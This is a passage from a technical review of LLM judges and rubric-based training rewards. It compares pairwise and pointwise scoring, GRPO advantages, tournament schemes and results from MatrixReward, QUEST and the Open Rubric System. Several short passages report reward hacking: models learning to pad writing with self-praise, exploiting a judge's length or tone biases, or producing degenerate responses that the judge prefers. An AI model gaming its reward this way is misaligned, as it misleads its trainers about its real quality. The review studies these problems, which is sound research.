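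If new judgements are similar to the earlier ones, the method mathematically guarantees that a judgement will be both correct and given a weight of 0.1 or less at most 10% of the time, and the same holds for any other threshold. The guarantee doesn't limit how often a wrong judgement gets a high weight. If all six wordings produce the same mistake, it counts in full.

Judges often share mistakes of this kind. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, with three language models on 5,003 judgements. On the errors Jev was most confident about, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. In most of the collections with graded scales, Jev was still generally less confident when it was wrong. Weighting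 by certainty can therefore help on average, but it can't correct a mistake that judges make confidently.

Letting the judge do the combining may not solve this either. A judge that rereads the responses can overrule a wrong verdict, but if it misread a response the first time, it may well misread it again.

### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments keeps the judge, criteria and verdicts the same and changes only whether the judge or a fixed rule combines them. Gunjal and colleagues change the judgements along with the combining method. Yang and colleagues keep the labels fixed but compare only different weights for the same rule. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes controls that vary the aggregation while fixing the criteria and training method, but when its judge scores the whole checklist at once, there are no separate verdicts to hold constant. CriterAlign's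 final judge gets the verdicts but also sees both programs, so it can compare the programs directly instead of combining the verdicts.

*Learning to Align Multi-Faceted Evaluation* (2025) introduces ARJudge, a system in which one model writes several analyses of the responses and another combines them into a final judgement. If the first model also recorded a verdict on each criterion, an experimenter could compare the judge with a fixed rule by replacing the second model with a formula and leaving everything else unchanged.

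A suitable test would collect pairwise verdicts once, from one judge, and then combine them in four ways.

| Who combines the verdicts | What they use |
|---|---|
| A rule with equal weights | The verdicts |
| A rule with weights estimated from other labelled pairs | The verdicts |
| The same judge | The prompt, criteria and verdicts |
| The same judge | The prompt, criteria, verdicts and both responses |

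Comparing the second and third versions would show whether the judge combines verdicts better than a well-chosen rule. Comparing the third and fourth would show how much the judge gains from rereading the responses. If the fourth version beat the second but the third didn't, the judge's advantage would come from correcting or adding to the verdicts, not from weighing them better.

The test should include both ordinary pairs and pairs in which one response has a disqualifying flaw, such as the overdose. People should label the better response in each pair. If the judge and the rule chose different winners in a fifth of the pairs, the test would need about 1,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-percentage-point difference in accuracy. The experimenter should also run the judge several times with the criteria in a different order, because a judge that is as accurate as the rule but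 picks different winners from run to run would be the worse choice.

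## What happens when comparisons are used as training rewards?

A judge's verdicts can train a language model as well as evaluate it. The model writes several responses to a prompt, the judge gives each a reward, and the training algorithm makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. The judge's ability to tell responses apart matters especially here because they all come from one model, so many are close in quality.

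Most of the work below uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It rewards a response for its lead over the rest of its group. If $R_i$ is the judge's reward for response $i$, the response's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s + \delta},$$

where $\bar R$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The small constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

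### Four scores

Suppose a judge scores four responses on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear differences | 0.20, 0.50, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.212 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| Tiny differences | 0.84, 0.85, 0.85, 0.86 | 0.007 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| Ties | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The tied group gives the model no training signal, even if one of the responses is better. In the group with tiny differences, dividing by a small standard deviation makes a gap of 0.02 count as much as a gap of 0.60. If the judge's scores vary by 0.01 from run to run, the next run could reverse the order, and training would then push the model just as strongly in the opposite direction.

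The same magnification occurs when an answer key supplies the rewards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that advantages grow when nearly all the answers to a question are right or nearly all are wrong. A correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only correct one among eight, but 1 if four are correct. The magnification does less harm here because the answer key gives the same result every time.

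Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *ArenaRL* that judges' scores become less useful as training succeeds, because the responses grow more alike and their scores fall within a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9. In an example with one prompt, scores for the same response varied between runs about as much as scores for different responses varied within a run. The differences within a run include this random variation, so little of the spread can have come from quality.

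Changing the algorithm only partly helps, because it can't restore a difference that the judge failed to record. In tests for *MatrixReward*, GRPO with one overall score per response averaged 54.8 over four benchmarks. Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division but also differs from GRPO in other ways, averaged 52.9 with the same kind of scores. DAPO, which among other changes drops groups that give no signal, reached 56.1.

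Comparisons produce fewer ties, but they can also magnify noise. If a judge ranks four equally good responses, they win all, two-thirds, one-third and none of their comparisons. GRPO then gives them advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same as if they had differed greatly in quality. A judge that always names a winner therefore produces a training signal for every group, even when the responses are equally good.

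### Turning comparisons into one reward per response

GRPO needs one number for each response, so comparison results must be converted. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares each response with an anchor drawn at random from the group. A response gets +1 if it beats the anchor and −1 otherwise, and this number is used directly as its advantage. The researchers wanted to replace a scoring model whose rewards had taught models to end creative writing with long explanations of how well it met the request.

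Suppose the true order of four responses, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D. If B is the anchor, A gets +1, while C and D both get −1 even though C is better than D. If A is the anchor, the other three get −1. Averaged over many draws of the anchor, the rewards would give the right order, but each group normally gets only one draw. The published formula also counts an undecided comparison as −1, so frequent ties would push the average reward below zero.

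An anchor from the group does have the advantage of improving along with the model, so nobody has to replace it during training.

Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, divide the group of responses to a prompt into random pairs and judge each pair in both orders. If the winner changes with the order, they drop both responses from the update, and a prompt with only such pairs produces no update. This keeps some noise out of training, but each response's reward depends on a single opponent, so the second-best response in the group will lose if it is paired with the best.

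A knockout tournament compares good responses more often than weak ones, because only winners advance. Zhang and colleagues tried pairing responses at random, but strong responses often met early and eliminated each other. They therefore first compare every response with an anchor, which is the response the model writes when it always chooses the most likely next word. They use the results to seed the tournament, so that the highest seed meets the lowest. A response's rank depends mainly on how far it gets, and average match scores separate responses that go out in the same round. Zhang and colleagues report that this method ranks responses almost as accurately as comparing all pairs.

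In *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), the judge compares several responses at once and picks which advance. Winners earn points in each round, and the system repeats the tournament with new random groups to reduce the effect of luck.

The most thorough method compares all pairs and uses each response's win rate as its reward. Judging $K$ criteria one at a time multiplies the number of calls by $K$.

| Method | Judge calls for $G$ responses | Calls for 8 responses |
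|---|---|---|
| Scoring each response | $G$ | 8 |
| Random pairs | $G/2$ | 4 |
| One anchor | $G-1$ | 7 |
| Seeded knockout | $2(G-1)$ | 14 |
| All pairs | $G(G-1)/2$ | 28 |
| All pairs, one criterion at a time | $K \cdot G(G-1)/2$ | 112 with 4 criteria |

Showing each pair in both orders doubles every figure except the first. A training run repeats these calls for thousands of groups. *MatrixReward* used 112 calls for each of 7,680 groups, or about 860,000 in all.

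### A reward that was always high and one that was always low

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, describe two rewards that failed when they trained AI agents to search the web and write reports. The first used pointwise scoring. The judge marked each criterion as satisfied (1), partly satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0), and the total was close to 1 in about half of all cases. The researchers suspect that the judge was generous because it had nothing to compare a report with.

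They then compared each report with one from a stronger teacher model, giving 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Early in training, the agent lost nearly every comparison. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, so a group of four losses provides no training signal, just as a group of four perfect scores would provide none.

In the final design, the judge reads both reports and gives each one a score from 0 to 10 on every criterion. A weighted sum turns these into an overall score between 0 and 1 for each report. If $J_c$ is the candidate's score and $J_r$ the reference report's, the result is

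$$\frac{J_c}{J_c + J_r}.$$

A report that matches the reference gets 0.5. Xie and colleagues then convert the result into one of five rewards. The table gives an example in which the reference scores 0.80.

| Candidate's score | Result | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or more | 0.5 or more | 1 |
| 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.475 to 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.65 to 0.72 | 0.45 to 0.475 | 0.5 |
| 0.59 to 0.65 | 0.425 to 0.45 | 0.25 |
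| Below 0.59 | Below 0.425 | 0 |

If the reward recorded only wins and losses, every report in the lower four rows would have got 0. With five levels, the agent can earn more by losing less badly. The levels also stop small random changes in score from affecting the reward, unless they cross a boundary. But a report gets no extra credit for being much better than the reference, so most rewards would be 1 if the agent began to write better reports than its teacher.

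This judge compares and scores at the same time, like the hybrid protocols in earlier sections. When describing the failures, Xie and colleagues give no benchmark results for the two discarded rewards, so we can't tell how much the new one improved the finished agent.

Xie and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward. Training was unstable, and the reports didn't improve. They had chosen the preferred report in each pair by its rubric score, and they think small differences in these scores often had little to do with real quality.

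### Win rates on each criterion

*MatrixReward* keeps a separate win rate for each criterion until the final step. In its worked example, the prompt asks for a poem about a girl who doesn't give the speaker butterflies, because butterflies leave and these feelings will last. The model wrote eight poems, and the judge compared all 28 pairs on four criteria. A win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5, so a poem that wins six of its seven comparisons on a criterion and ties the other has a win rate of 93% on that criterion.

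| | Is an original poem | Expresses the contrast | Poetic craft | Sincere tone | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem 8 | 82% | 86% | 93% | 86% | 0.95 |
| Poem 1 | 29% | 64% | 14% | 36% | 0.42 |
| Poem 3 | 29% | 0% | 29% | 7% | 0.07 |
| Weight in the rubric | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | |
| Weight from the win rates | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.20 | |
| Combined weight | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.20 | |

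The method calculates a second set of weights from the win rates themselves. A criterion gets more weight if its win rates are spread out and if they follow a different pattern from those on other criteria. After rescaling each criterion's win rates to run from 0 to 1, let $\sigma_k$ be their standard deviation on criterion $k$, and $\rho_{kl}$ their correlation with the win rates on criterion $l$. The weight is proportional to

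$$\sigma_k \sum_{l \neq k} (1 - \rho_{kl}).$$

In the example, tone has the largest spread but gets the lowest weight, because poems that won on tone also tended to win on the other criteria. This weighting reduces double counting without anyone having to identify the overlap. It can also penalise a criterion unfairly, because two criteria can be correlated without measuring the same thing.

A formula then mixes the two sets of weights. Here it gave the rubric's own weights an 84% share, so the final weights hardly changed.

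### Distance from the best and worst profiles

The last step turns the four win rates into one reward. The system scales each criterion's win rates, multiplies them by its weight, and builds two imaginary responses. One has the highest value that any poem achieved on each criterion, and the other has the lowest. If $D^+$ is a poem's distance from the best profile and $D^-$ its distance from the worst, its reward is

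$$r = \frac{D^-}{D^+ + D^-}.$$

Poem 8 is 0.013 from the best profile and 0.232 from the worst, so its reward is 0.232/0.245, or 0.95.

This rule treats uneven responses differently than a weighted mean does. Suppose four criteria have equal weights, the best profile scores 1 on each, and the worst scores 0 on each.

| Values on the four criteria | Mean | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
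| 0.65, 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Uneven scores across criteria pull the reward towards 0.5. A strong response that fails one criterion completely can therefore lose to a more even one with a lower mean, so high scores on other criteria only partly compensate for the failure. But the failure isn't a veto, because the response would still beat one that scores 0.60 on every criterion. Among weak responses, the rule instead favours uneven ones.

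### What the comparisons and the rule each added

The *MatrixReward* experiments trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 2,560 prompts with eight responses per prompt. The table shows average scores over four benchmarks.

| What the judge did | How the system combined the criteria | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Compared pairs on each criterion | Distance from best and worst profiles | 63.02 |
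| Compared pairs on each criterion | Weighted mean of win rates | 59.83 |
| Scored each response on each criterion | Distance from best and worst profiles | 57.86 |
| Compared pairs overall, with the rubric in view | None needed | 61.79 |
| Scored each response overall (DAPO) | None needed | 56.09 |

One experiment measured the effects of two changes separately, which few other studies do. Replacing pointwise scores with comparisons added 5.2 points, and replacing the weighted mean with distances added 3.2.

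Judging each criterion separately and then taking a weighted mean did 2 points worse than making one overall comparison of each pair, which used a quarter of the calls. With the distance rule, judging each criterion separately beat the overall comparison by 1.2 points. How the comparisons are turned into rewards also matters, since adaptations of *ArenaRL* and *Tournament-GRPO* averaged only 58.62 and 57.82 in the same tests.

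The 5.2-point gain from comparison may not reflect better responses, because about 84% of it comes from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2, two benchmarks that also compare responses with an anchor. Comparison added 13 points on AlpacaEval 2 but less than 2 each on WildBench and WritingBench. Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern with human judges, with pairwise training looking better in pairwise tests.

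Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was the judge both in training and on all four benchmarks. A model trained on this judge's preferences can raise its benchmark scores by learning what the judge prefers, including any bias towards a certain length or tone. The pointwise versions were trained on the same judge's scores, while the pairwise versions were trained on its preferences between answers, which are what AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2 measure. *MatrixReward* led DAPO by even more when the trained model was the older Qwen2.5-7B (49.84 against 39.93), but testing the finished models with a different judge would be a more useful check.

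The comparisons also took a lot of computation. *MatrixReward*'s judge processed 2 billion tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), compared with 0.07 billion for DAPO.

### Training with the Open Rubric System

Jia and colleagues also tested the Open Rubric System as a training reward, with an anchor drawn from each group. They trained the same model on the same data with three rewards: a conventional reward model that gives each response one score, a pointwise version of their system, and the full pairwise system.

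| Benchmark | What it tests | Reward model | Pointwise version | Pairwise system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following explicit instructions | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale | following many instructions at once | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench | understanding emotions | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 | judging creative writing | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | short factual questions | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
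| **Average** | | **68.4** | **69.4** | **71.3** |

The pairwise system had the best average, but most of its lead came from JudgeMark-v2. Without that benchmark, it led the reward model by about 1 point, and the pointwise version had no lead. The pairwise system came last on EQ-Bench, a point below the reward model. Jia and colleagues give examples in which their model writes with more emotion and takes clearer positions, but its understanding of other people's emotions doesn't seem to have improved.

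The system writes criteria for each comparison with the anchor, so it may reward one response for being safer than the anchor and another for being quicker to read. GRPO-style training treats the two rewards as comparable, although they measure different things. Scoring every response with a fixed rubric avoids this problem.

Jia and colleagues tested only one trained model, which had 235 billion parameters. The judge ran on 128 graphics processors, and judging took 45% of the time in each training step, more than writing the responses did.

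Another group's test was less favourable to the Open Rubric System. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRS*, trained the much smaller Qwen3-4B with several rewards, using Qwen3.5-27B as the judge. Three other models judged the results, so a trained model couldn't do well just by matching the preferences of the judge used in training. On writing, the Open Rubric System raised the score from the untrained model's 54.9 to 56.4, and a pointwise reward with a rubric for each prompt raised it to 56.5. On role-play, both lowered the score from 60.9, the Open Rubric System to 58.6 and the pointwise reward to 60.0.

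These results don't directly contradict those of Jia and colleagues, because the models, judges and tasks were different. The researchers also had an interest in promoting their own method, EvoRS, which scores each response alone. Every five training steps, EvoRS revises the criteria and scoring rules if it finds that they no longer separate responses or that the model has learned to exploit them. It scored 57.0 on writing and 65.7 on role-play, the best results in both. Pointwise scoring can therefore remain useful in training if a person or program keeps adjusting it.

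### Requirements that a program can check

The Open Rubric System keeps pointwise scoring for word limits, formats and other checkable requirements. Suppose a prompt sets a 200-word limit, the anchor has 320 words and a response has 300. A comparison on length favours the response, so training would reward it for breaking the limit by less. A program that counts words gives both −1 because both exceed the limit.

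A program that checks formatting gives the same answer every time, so it adds no noise for GRPO to magnify. A model judge comparing two responses on formatting, by contrast, may be influenced by their tone. Jia and colleagues add the results of the program's checks to the reward from the comparison, partly to stop the model being trained from finding degenerate responses that the judge prefers.

The Open Rubric System adds the results of its checks to the reward, but in *QUEST*, Xie and colleagues attach a check by multiplication. If $q$ is the reward for the quality of a report and $f$ the share of its checkable citations that support its claims, the total is

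$$R = 0.75\,q + 0.25\,q f.$$

A report with a quality reward of 0.5 and 80% sound citations gets a total reward of 0.475. If its quality reward is 0, the total is 0 even with perfect citations. The agent therefore can't make up for a useless report by citing it well, as it could if good citations added a bonus to the reward.

A model can learn nothing even from an exact check, such as a word limit. If every response in a group exceeds the limit, all of them receive the same penalty, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The model starts to learn the limit only when at least one response stays within it.
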